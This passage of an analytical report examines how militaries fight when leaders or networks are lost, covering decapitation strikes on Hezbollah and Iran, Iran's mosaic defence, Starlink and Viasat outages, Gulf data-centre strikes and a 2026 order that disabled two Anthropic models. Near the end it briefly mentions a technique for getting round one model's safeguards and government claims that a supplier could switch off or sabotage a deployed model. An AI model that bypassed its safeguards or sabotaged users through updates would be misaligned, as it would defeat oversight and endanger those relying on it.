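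The order of 2 April 2003 applies more directly to AI-integrated command. Iraq's divisions suffered because one man with a false picture could move them all. A central AI system that misread an attack could do the same, even with every link intact. Saddam's generals had learned not to bring him bad news, and analysts who habitually accept a model's recommendations could similarly leave errors uncorrected, even without fear of punishment. The corps commander's remedy of wires, runners and permission to act would help against a cut link, but not against a wrong order from above.

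All these campaigns also tested the weaker side's command. The United States, whose forces are among the most dependent on software today, bombed Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but its own headquarters never came under comparable attack in either war. Its forces' size, training and wealth might let them recover faster than Iraq's did, but they have had less practice working without their networks than an army that expected from the first day to lose its own.

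Future evaluators might have better evidence than the survey team in 1991, which could not find out which Iraqi units had received which orders. An AI-integrated command system can record each report, recommendation and order with its arrival time. Evaluators could use those logs to see when a unit lost contact and what it did next, provided that the unit kept its own copy and its government gave them access.

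## Campaigns against leaders and networks, 2022–2026

Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya could do little damage to the countries that bombed them. The campaigns since 2022 are more varied. Russia tried to topple Ukraine's government within days, Israel killed most of Hezbollah's leaders, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which replied with missiles and drones across the Middle East. Iran's replies are useful evidence because the governments under fire counted them daily, giving a running measure of how its forces performed as they lost their communication links. Evaluators of the 1991 campaign against Iraq had no such measure.

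### Ukraine, February 2022

Russia began its invasion on 24 February 2022 by firing more than 100 missiles, mainly at air-defence sites, airfields and headquarters. Airborne troops landed near Kyiv to open a route to the government, and a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems that the Ukrainian army used.

Many Ukrainian air-defence batteries had moved shortly before the attack. That saved them from missiles aimed at their old positions, but they could not fire while moving, and for the first few days Russian aircraft flew deep into the country. By early March enough batteries were working again that Russian pilots mostly stopped flying at medium and high altitude over Ukrainian-held territory.

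President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv and never lost touch with his generals, so we can learn little from Ukraine about how a force fights without its leaders. Russia also left most of the mobile phone network standing, perhaps because it expected to need the network itself after a quick victory. Ukrainian civilians used it to report the movements of Russian columns. The worst breakdown in command around Kyiv was on the Russian side. Units that had learned of the invasion at the last moment lost touch with one another and talked on open radio channels, where the Ukrainians could listen.

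Ukraine came to depend on Starlink and on cloud servers abroad only after these strikes. An enemy repeating them today would have fewer links to target, and each would matter more.

### Hezbollah, September 2024

Early in 2024 Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and trains, told members to stop using mobile phones because Israel could track them. Many switched to pagers as a fallback, but Israel had infiltrated the supply chain and hidden explosives in the devices. The pagers blew up on 17 September and a batch of walkie-talkies the next day, killing dozens of people, including children, and injuring thousands. An enemy may therefore have compromised a backup link before anyone needs it.

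Israeli strikes then killed the senior commanders of Hezbollah's elite Radwan force on 20 September, Nasrallah on 27 September, and his expected successor a week later. Hezbollah did not name a new leader until 29 October. During those weeks it never fired the thousands of rockets a day that Israeli planners had feared. Small teams in the villages of southern Lebanon still fought the Israeli troops who crossed the border, because that fighting needed few orders from above. Rocket fire later recovered somewhat, reaching about 250 projectiles on 24 November, three days before a ceasefire took effect. Hezbollah accepted the ceasefire without the end to the war in Gaza that Nasrallah had demanded.

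Israel's campaign against Hezbollah's leaders is probably the best recent case for decapitation, but Israel was bombing rocket stores and launchers in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much of Hezbollah's silence came from missing orders. The damage seems to have lasted. Rinder and Tabatabai (2026), in *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?*, note that Hezbollah responded much less than expected to the attack on Iran in 2026. They think Iran's allies might have been more willing and able to help if Israel had not spent the previous years killing their leaders.

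### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Within tens of hours, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the regime and holds its missiles, lost its commander-in-chief and the head of its Aerospace Force, according to Modern Diplomacy's *General Mousavi's Appointment amid the Iran–Israel War* (2025). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, quickly appointed replacements. General Abdolrahim Mousavi of the regular army became chief of the armed forces, and Mohammad Pakpour, who led the IRGC's ground troops, took command of the IRGC.

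Iran fired its first salvo that same night and kept firing until minutes before the fighting stopped on 24 June, though its salvos became smaller and less coordinated. It had reportedly planned to answer with 1,000 ballistic missiles, but the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, had counted only about 200 by the second day (Fortune, 2025). *Shielded by Fire* (2025), from JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel, gives a total of 574 for the twelve days.

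ISW attributed the shortfall to destroyed launchers and silos. Cicurel's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025) gave the same reason for a severe drop in fire after 17 June, and JINSA estimates that Iran's launchers fell from nearly 500 to roughly 100. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), by two Brazilian military researchers in Small Wars Journal, finds that explanation plausible but adds that the deaths of generals at several levels probably caused some of the disorder. According to Iran International, the IRGC's spokesman later insisted that Iran had rapidly restored its command structure. He had obvious reasons to say so, but the posts were filled and the missile fire continued.

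### Mosaic defence

Iran already had a plan for fighting without its leaders. In 2005, after seeing Saddam Hussein's centralised army collapse, General Mohammad Ali Jafari of the IRGC drew up what Iranians call mosaic defence. From about 2007 the IRGC reorganised into 31 provincial commands. Mohan (2026), a retired Indian air vice marshal, writes in *Mosaic Defence* that each command has its own intelligence staff, logistics, and stocks of missiles and drones. Each can also call up the Basij, a volunteer militia with bases in ordinary neighbourhoods. Most important, each has pre-delegated authority, so it can act on general instructions issued beforehand if it loses contact with Tehran.

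A second arrangement, the "fourth successor" model, names replacements several ranks down for every senior post. Suppose an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of killing any one person on a list of four. The chance of killing all four is under 1 per cent (0.3⁴) if they are in different places, but 30 per cent if they are in the same room.

In the network models, if Tehran is removed from this design, the largest group that can still communicate is one command out of 31, or about 3 per cent of the force. A model that counts only the largest group would show near-total collapse, but all 31 commands might still be firing, though they could no longer act together.

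The doctrine may explain less about missiles than its admirers think. Jafari designed the full system to defeat a land invasion, as the Small Wars Journal article points out. *Constrained Shield* (Little, 2026), a paper from an analysis group at US Central Command, notes that the IRGC's Aerospace Force, a separate branch, holds the ballistic missiles. Just Security (2026) reports that the 31 commands had launch authority in advance, and Mohan credits them with the missile fire of 2026, but public evidence doesn't make clear how the provincial commanders and the Aerospace Force divided control of the launchers. Mohan also found no sign that Iran had ever rehearsed the whole structure with Tehran cut off.

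### 28 February 2026

On the first day of the war, US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, the chief of the armed forces, the IRGC's commander-in-chief, the defence minister, and Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of the Defence Council. Several of them died at a meeting of that council. According to ISW (2026), Iran had formed it in August 2025 to streamline wartime decisions after the confusion of June. Mousavi and Pakpour, both promoted eight months earlier to replace commanders who had died, were among those killed.

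Iran retaliated the same day by firing missiles or drones at Israel and, according to CFR (2026), at all six Gulf monarchies. Attackers who expected a pause instead faced the heaviest day of fire in the war.

Further strikes killed Ali Larijani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March and the commander of the IRGC's navy on 26 March. By the ceasefire of 8 April, the dead included about 50 senior officials. Majid Mousavi, who had commanded the Aerospace Force since June 2025, still held the post in November 2026, when he appeared in footage of a new underground missile site described in Iran International's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards unveil new underground missile site* (2026). The branch that fired most of the missiles therefore lost its superiors and many officers but apparently not its own commander, which makes the case a milder test than the casualty list suggests.

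On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described military units as "independent and somewhat isolated" and blamed that isolation for strikes on Oman. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the units were acting on general instructions given in advance. An interim council took over within a day, and about a week later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba. ISW judges that General Ahmad Vahidi led the IRGC in practice from the day Pakpour died, although Mojtaba formally filled the senior posts only in August. By mid-April, according to ISW, Vahidi and his circle had probably gained control of both the military response and the negotiating position. If that is right, the worst of the disruption at the top lasted between one and seven weeks.

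Residents of Yazd, a desert city beside a buried missile complex, told The Irish Times (2026) that Iran kept launching until the final moments before the ceasefire. This timing suggests that orders were reaching at least some crews by the end, since the crews had some way of knowing when to stop. They could have learned of the ceasefire from television, though, rather than over a military link.

### What the launch figures can and cannot show

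All the counts show a steep fall in launches after the first day. JINSA recorded 428 ballistic missiles and 345 drones on 28 February. On 4 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, said that missile launches were down 86 per cent from the first day and drone launches 73 per cent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). FPRI (2026), a Philadelphia think tank, put the falls at about 90 and 83 per cent after day five. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported 480 launches on the first day and a drop of 92 per cent by 9 March.

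Then the decline more or less stopped. In early April a Western official estimated that Iran could still fire 15 to 30 ballistic missiles and 50 to 100 drones a day, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Those estimates were 93 to 96 per cent below JINSA's first-day figure for missiles and 71 to 86 per cent below its figure for drones.

A percentage fall in launches measured from the first day overstates what the bombing did. Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles when the war began. At 428 a day, Iran would have run out in under six days even without any bombing of its launchers, so a large part of the fall would have happened anyway.

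Arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between the three proposed explanations for the rest. Suppose daily launches depend on how many launchers can fire, how many crews have authority to fire, and how fast those crews are allowed to use their missiles. All the percentages in the table are invented.

| Situation | Launchers able to fire | Crews with authority | Permitted rate of fire | Missiles a day |
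|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 428 |
| Launchers destroyed | 10% | 100% | 100% | 43 |
| Command lost | 100% | 10% | 100% | 43 |
| Rationing | 100% | 100% | 10% | 43 |
| Some of each | 50% | 50% | 40% | 43 |

The evidence is most direct for the loss of launchers. A missile is useless without a launcher, the security scholar Mauro Gilli told The Irish Times in *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). Launchers have to leave their shelters to fire, and some American aircraft followed them back and destroyed them there, Kasapoğlu (2026) writes in *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, a Hudson Institute report. Israel said it had disabled 70 per cent of the launchers by day 16, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

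Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026) reports that US intelligence gave a lower estimate of the damage, judging after more than a month of war that Iran still had about half its launchers. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance is disabled but not destroyed. But if half the launchers were usable and fire was down by 90 per cent, each usable launcher was firing at a fifth of its original rate, which the destruction of other launchers cannot explain. One plausible explanation is that crews stayed in the tunnels for fear of the aircraft overhead, even though their launchers were intact and they were still in touch with their commanders.

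Rationing also has support. The Financial Times, as summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Iran adapts small strike strategy as missile reserves shrink* (2026), reported experts' view that Tehran was deliberately holding missiles back because it could not replace them quickly under fire. Kasapoğlu cites a New York Times report from May that the IRGC may have kept 70 per cent of its pre-war stock. That is hard to reconcile with his own total of more than 2,000 missiles launched, even allowing for launches after May. If Iran began with 2,500 missiles, as Israel estimated, firing close to 2,000 would have left about 20 per cent. Either Israel's estimate was far too low, Iran built missiles very fast, or one of the other figures is wrong.

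Treating the fall in launches as a fall in missile stocks leads to clear errors. *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026), a modelling paper on Iran, uses the reported 90 per cent drop in launches over seven days to fit an exponential curve to the missile inventory, with a half-life of about 2.1 days. With a starting stock of 2,500 missiles, the curve leaves 250 after one week, 25 after two, and less than one after four. But Iran was still firing at least 15 a day more than five weeks into the war. JINSA made a similar mistake when it forecast that Iran could lose the ability to fire at Israel within days or a week.

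Loss of command is the explanation that matters most for AI-integrated forces, and the hardest to see from outside. Bilar (2026) tested whether it could be detected from launch rates, using an agent-based simulation, in which each launch crew follows its own rules and the overall pattern emerges from their actions. He modelled the Aerospace Force's crews under three assumptions: a dispersed but functioning command still directed them, they carried out a prewar plan with nobody directing them, or command was partly broken and they operated under a mix of the two.

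Across 1,350 runs, the launch rates under the three assumptions were statistically indistinguishable. The largest effect size, a rank-biserial correlation, was below 0.08. At that size, someone given one random run from each of two assumptions and using the launch rates to guess which was which would be right at most 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One measurement did separate them. Bilar calls it the emergent target ratio, which, judging by the name, is the share of fire aimed at targets that appeared only after the war began. Its effect size was 0.67, which would make the same guess right about 84 times in 100. A strike on a radar that arrived last week means that somebody found it and told a crew, whereas a decades-old air base could be on any pre-war list, so a strike on it reveals nothing about who is in charge. Bilar adds that nobody can currently calculate the ratio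 from open sources.

The original model assumed that only about a quarter of the launchers survived the first week. When US intelligence estimated 40 to 50 per cent survival at the ceasefire, Bilar ran the simulation again with three levels of losses and three rules for saving missiles. This time 107 of 108 tests found no difference in launch rates. (Chance alone would produce about five exceptions in 108 independent tests.) He now advises attacking launchers before command posts only under certain conditions.

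Bilar's simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and he calibrated it on open-source data that he later had to correct. But the real wars support the same conclusion. Fire fell steeply both in June 2025, when Iranian command was by most accounts in disarray, and in 2026, when mosaic defence was supposed to be working. An outsider could not tell from the launch curves alone which war was which. The problem would be at least as bad with machines. Bilar's second assumption, that crews work through a fixed plan with nobody directing them, is close to the case of a drone set to continue its task when it loses its link. An enemy counting launches could not tell whether anyone was still in command of such a drone.

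### Did decapitation work?

American and Israeli officials at first thought the strikes had severely damaged Iran's ability to run the war and instruct its forces. They told The Jerusalem Post so at the end of the fifth day, adding that Iran's launches were mostly sporadic. They credited strikes on mid-level commanders and command centres as well as on top leaders. After three weeks, the *Interim Assessment* (2026) by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, described a significant blow to all of Iran's core capabilities.

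Later evaluations are more skeptical. Rinder and Tabatabai, writing in May for the legal and security site Lawfare, found no obvious paralysis after Khamenei's death, although the loss of so many leaders made coordination harder. They also say that Iran intensified its response in the days after the strike, which can be true of the number of countries it attacked but not of the number of missiles. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argued in July that claims of decisive damage had been premature, since Iran was still hitting countries that host US bases nearly five months into the war.

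Little's paper from US Central Command gives the views of its contributors, not of the command, and relies mostly on open sources. It finds that the two wars hurt the regular armed forces most, especially their air defences, warships and airfields, and left the IRGC's missiles and drones as Iran's main means of striking back. Kasapoğlu, a critic of the Iranian government, reached a similar view in September, finding that the missile and drone forces had taken heavy losses but kept their discipline and cohesion. No large unit had defected, unlike in Iraq in 2003, when the army went home. RUSI's Antonio Giustozzi, who interviewed IRGC members about both wars, describes the period in *The Iranian Armed Forces and the Third Gulf War* (2026) as one of adapting, struggling and adapting again.

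The two camps disagree more about what to count than about the facts. Nearly everyone, including Araghchi, accepts that coordination suffered. Mohan cites a description of a shift from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches, and by April Iran was firing at Israel in volleys of one or two missiles.

Simultaneous fire matters because it can overwhelm defences. A defender who can handle ten missiles at a time can stop all 31 if 31 commands each fire one at a moment of their own choosing, but 21 get past if the commands fire together. Mosaic defence keeps the 31 missiles but gives up firing them together, and a count of launches doesn't show this loss.

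The hit rates, however, suggest that the loss was smaller than this example implies. In June 2025, 49 of Iran's 574 missiles (about 8.5 per cent) struck populated areas, infrastructure or bases. In 2026, by Kasapoğlu's figures, nearly 170 of more than 2,000 (about 8 per cent) got through. The definitions differ, and so do the defenders, many of which were Gulf states in 2026. Chatham House suggests that Iran may have done as well with smaller salvos because it chose its targets more carefully, going for ports and energy plants, where one hit does great economic damage. Such careful targeting also seems more consistent with some central direction than with 31 commands working through old lists.

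How Iran stayed in contact is mostly guesswork. Robert Tollast of RUSI told the *Financial Times* (*Military briefing*, 2026) that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. He suggested they may have used field telephones, messengers, or a reported military fibre-optic system, since radios and mobile phones would have given them away. Iraq's army relied on similar methods in 1991.

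By late summer, something like normal command had returned. On 30 August, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that were reportedly about to lay mines by rocket in the Strait of Hormuz, and the IRGC answered with missiles at American bases in Jordan. The bases were old targets, but hitting them in reply to a particular strike took a new decision, and it is hard to see how a crew working from pre-war instructions could have made it.

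The 2026 strikes broke up Iranian command for a time but did not stop the force from fighting. By the two measures set out at the start, Iran avoided paralysis, but as Mohan points out, a force this hard to decapitate is also hard for its own government to control.

### The side that used AI

The forces that lost their leaders in these campaigns did not depend on AI, while the Americans targeting those leaders used it heavily. Iran's survival is therefore limited evidence about AI-integrated command.

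An Iranian launch crew can fire at an air base using coordinates written down months earlier, but a pilot hunting mobile launchers needs recent images. If the American links had failed, pre-delegated authority would have allowed that pilot to attack, but she could no longer have found the launchers. Mosaic defence is good evidence that delegation can keep a simple, planned task going, but much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on a continuous flow of data, which are the ones armed forces are giving to AI.

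The networked side lost some links because Iran targeted its sensors. In early March, Iran attacked radars in Jordan that guide THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) found that strikes on major radars, and on their communications with interceptor batteries, had eroded the warning network, though the defences still stopped most of what Iran fired. A RUSI commentary reported damage to at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals. It warned that defenders were using as many as 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile, an unsustainable rate.

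Damage like this is easy to miss. A battery with 60 interceptors that normally fires two at each incoming missile can engage 30 missiles. If poor radar data makes it fire ten at each, it can engage only six. The interception rate for those six would look normal, so the ratio R, measured by missiles stopped, would stay near 1 until the interceptors ran out and then fall to zero. This is the pattern of a catastrophic failure, even though only part of the radar data was lost.

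Iran hit the sensors and some of the satellite links. No public report describes a successful attack on the cloud servers behind Maven or on the language model that Central Command was using, so the war did not test how American targeting would work without them.

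## Real outages in networked military and civilian systems

Several outages have tested software-reliant forces more directly than the war with Iran did. Since 2022, armies and companies have lost satellite links, intelligence feeds, data centres and AI models, sometimes because of an enemy and sometimes because of their own suppliers.

### Viasat, February 2022

The cyberattack on Viasat on the morning of the Russian invasion took modems offline but did not affect the satellite. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once, which overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe dropped off the network, including most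 of the active ones in Ukraine. The management system was a hub, though a map of customers' traffic would probably not have shown it as a busy one.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 that the Viasat hack had caused a "really huge loss in communications". Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* reports that he explained months later that he had meant the loss of a backup. The army relied first on landlines, which still worked. Some readers objected that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much.

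Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) agree with Zhora and judge that the attack had a limited effect on the campaign. The Carnegie Endowment considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications. Jamming clearly worsened them. The commander of Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade said his communications were "completely paralyzed" at times, and commanders had to drive to their troops to give orders.

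Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days. Viasat stabilised its network within several days, but many modems had to be replaced, which took longer. The company had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March. According to the summary of *Defending KA-SAT*, a DEF CON talk by Viasat staff, attacks on the network continued for many weeks.

The same attack cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German firm Enercon, but the turbines kept turning because each has its own controller and measures the wind on site. A gun battery that gets its targets from a distant headquarters would stop receiving them if its link were cut. A turbine running without supervision is also much less dangerous than an unsupervised weapon.

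### The fallback becomes the main link

Ukraine replaced Viasat with Starlink, which worked so well that the army built its drone operations around it. The Insider describes Starlink as the main tool of communication and combat command across the Ukrainian armed forces, with only a few thousand terminals on Starshield, the better-protected military version. The emergency fallback had become a new hub, controlled by a private company in California.

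The first known deliberate cut came around 30 September 2022. The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints a Reuters investigation in which three people familiar with the order said that Elon Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later retook the town and the city of Kherson, so the outage spoiled one operation but did not reverse the campaign.

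SpaceX calls the Reuters report inaccurate but did not specify any errors. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or exactly why Musk ordered it, though the three sources believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon for an explanation and learned very little. They could not tell whether the cause was sabotage, a fault or a decision to cut service, and each would have called for a different response.

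On 24 July 2025 a failure in Starlink's internal software disconnected tens of thousands of users around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Service returned after about two and a half hours, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), another Reuters story. During the outage, crews flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, presumably because those drones send their pictures straight to the pilot by radio. One drone commander said his unit postponed several operations.

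Brovdi's units improvised, so the loss was not total. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded OCHI, a system that gathers video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, was more pessimistic. He told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone", and he wanted local systems that do not need it. His advice is more credible because it is awkward for the founder of a centralised product to give. The outage lasted for a few hours of one night, and nobody knows what Ukraine would have lost if it had lasted three days, or if Russia had known in advance and attacked.

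### Russia loses Starlink, February 2026

Russia never had official access to Starlink. According to the Carnegie Endowment, reports emerged from 2024 that Russian soldiers were using terminals imported through other countries and registered to front men, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to long-range drones. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX then switched off every terminal in the country that was not on a list approved in Kyiv. Adams's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (BBC) dates this to 1 February 2026, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives 5 February.

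The effect was quick. A Ukrainian analyst told Adams that Russian operators could no longer steer drones by live video onto targets 100 to 250 kilometres behind the front. Front-line infantry lost track of neighbouring units. The Atlantic Council relays a report that twelve Russian soldiers died from friendly fire after a terminal failed. A Ukrainian drone operator guessed that the Russians in his sector had lost half their capacity to attack.

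Russia's rear headquarters suffered least, since they had cables and large satellite dishes. The mobile units in front had to find substitutes, and within days they were using:

- radio, which let Ukrainian soldiers listen in
- wired lines
- Wi-Fi relays on pylons and towers, where drones reportedly hunted the men installing them
- mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another
- terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites, which OSW says were reaching the front in bulk by 9 February

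None of the replacements for Starlink matched it. The Russian satellite equipment needs larger antennas and more power, and its signals take longer to travel. The loss of Starlink forced some Russian units onto radio without any bombing, whereas hundreds of bombs in the 1991 Gulf War mostly failed to force Iraqi commanders to use radio.

Soldiers who badly want a link back are also easy to deceive. Within days of Russian terminals being cut off, Ukrainian volunteers from the group InformNapalm posed as a service that could reconnect them and persuaded users to reveal details of 2,425 terminals. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front.

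Estimates of Ukraine's territorial gains differ. The Atlantic Council cites reports of more than 200 square kilometres retaken in five days. A spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed that any major counter-offensive had taken place, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked much of the recovered land as contested. According to ISW figures in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026), Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023. Weather and troop rotations may have contributed to the gains, and one soldier told Adams that the shelling continued as before.

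*What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports that Russian shelling had risen again by the middle of the month, but that it fell mostly on positions the Russians had mapped long before. Iran's missile crews likewise kept firing at fixed targets after losing their leaders.

A month after the cut, analysts who spoke to The Moscow Times warned against calling it a systemic collapse. The Institute for the Study of War expected the cut to hamper Russian strikes far behind the front but not those closer in. The Russian army degraded gracefully, losing mainly the functions that needed the most data, partly because it had fought for years without Starlink and still had its older equipment, including cables.

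According to Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine*, the shutdown also disconnected many Ukrainian units that had been using unregistered terminals. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser in charge of the matter, had an obvious interest in minimising the disruption. He said it caused no serious problems because nearly all users had managed to register.

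### A week without American intelligence

Ukraine also lost a link because of a political decision rather than a technical fault. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and restricted its access to some commercial satellite images that the US government pays for. Sharing resumed on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. During the pause, Ukraine still had its own drones and whatever its European allies could supply.

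During the same days, Russian troops overran most of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their offensive was already under way when the pause began, and Russian drones had been choking off the only good supply road into the area for weeks. The pause lasted only about a week, which is too short to separate its effect from theirs. A pause of that length would mostly affect strikes on moving targets deep behind Russian lines, for which Ukraine had few intelligence sources of its own. A headquarters would notice the effect gradually, as its last pictures went out of date.

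### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

Israel watched its border with Gaza through cameras and sensors, and lookouts in war rooms could fire some of the machine guns along the fence by remote control. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications masts and the remote-controlled guns. JNS reported, citing the Israeli army's findings, that the attack involved 57 drones, at least 3,889 rockets and 114 breaches in the barrier, through which about 5,500 people crossed.

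The base at Nahal Oz housed one of those war rooms. Hamas had studied hundreds of social-media posts by soldiers stationed there, and Jewish World News reports that the group knew where they slept and where to find the communications equipment, the cameras and the war room. One guard protected the perimeter. The army's investigators concluded that the fight for the base was decided within minutes. Fifty-three soldiers died, 16 of them lookouts, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. The first attackers arrived at about 6:30 a.m., and Israel National News reports that the base was reported clear on the army's network at 5 p.m.

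The base's fallback was soldiers with rifles, but far too few were ready to fight. Air support still worked to some degree, and at 08:04 a drone strike on attackers near the lookouts' quarters saved 11 soldiers.

At headquarters, the damage was a lack of timely information. Southern Command learned of one of the attacks only at 13:30, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF probe finds it failed to properly respond to Oct. 7*, and commandos arrived at 14:20, by which time the attackers had killed or abducted dozens of people. DW's *Israeli military says it failed to protect civilians* describes the army's finding that it had no accurate picture of events in Kibbutz Be'eri until the afternoon. Residents of Be'eri were sending WhatsApp messages with the information headquarters lacked, and some asked where the army was. In Ukraine in 2022, civilians' phone reports on Russian columns reached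 people who could act on them, but the Israeli army had no working way to turn such messages into a map.

It is hard to say how much of the disaster came from the cut links. The army had never prepared for an invasion on this scale and had misjudged what Hamas intended. Even with every camera working, the lookouts would have had few troops to call. But the remote system was part of the reason commanders felt able to keep so few troops there, and it failed all at once because the attackers had time to learn where its parts were. Small dependencies also mattered. At Kibbutz Nahal Oz, near the base, a power cut disabled the security cameras, and Ynet reports that the kibbutz had no backup generator and had received no defence ministry money for the cameras.

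This is the clearest catastrophic failure among the military cases, and it involved little AI. An AI system that combined data from the border's sensors would have depended on the same masts and cameras.

### Data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

Cloud companies run several data centres, called availability zones, in each region so that if one fails the others take over. If each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of being down on any given day, and they fail independently, two or more will be down together about one day in nine years. That estimate assumes unrelated failures, such as fires and power cuts, so it does not apply when an enemy attacks several zones on the same night.

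Iranian drones disrupted Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, on 1 March 2026. The company said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged infrastructure near a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's statement, quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, describes structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out the fires. Two of Amazon's three Emirati zones were badly impaired. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, losing both at once defeated the standard recovery plans. Customers with copies of their data in another region could switch to those copies, while the others had to wait.

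The outage disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software, and Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again later in the month.

According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Even if they did, an American user could have reached Claude through a data centre on another continent, provided the connection there was good.

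The strikes are more worrying for Ukraine than for the Pentagon, because Ukraine relies on foreign borders to protect Delta's servers. Iran hit data centres in Gulf states that hosted American bases but were not bombing it. Russia may be more cautious about striking Europe, but distance and borders protect a server only while the enemy fears the consequences of a strike abroad.

### A model withdrawn overnight

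At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order banned access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

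The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and its log is a rare record of a model becoming unavailable (Willison, 2026). The script received a normal answer at 6:58 p.m. California time. A minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the order, it received an error that recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

The government was concerned about a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department had imposed the controls through a letter to one company, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The government later allowed release to certain trusted partners. The 19-day gap ended on 1 July, when Anthropic restored general access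 after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Fortune, 2026).

The documented effect on defence users is small. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two anonymous sources, that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, lost access to Mythos 5. One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. No public account describes what work stopped, or any effect on a unit in combat. An analyst who switches to an earlier model loses some quality, but much less than one who goes back to paper. However, a tool built and tested around one model may behave differently with another, and nobody has published how the NSA's tools behaved.

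The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the risk that the supplier itself might cut the link. According to AI News (2026), the government's lawyers argued in filings that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning off Claude or sending it harmful updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the lawyers also warned of "an operational veto" and of restrictions hidden in the software. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the court it has no "kill switch" and cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them.

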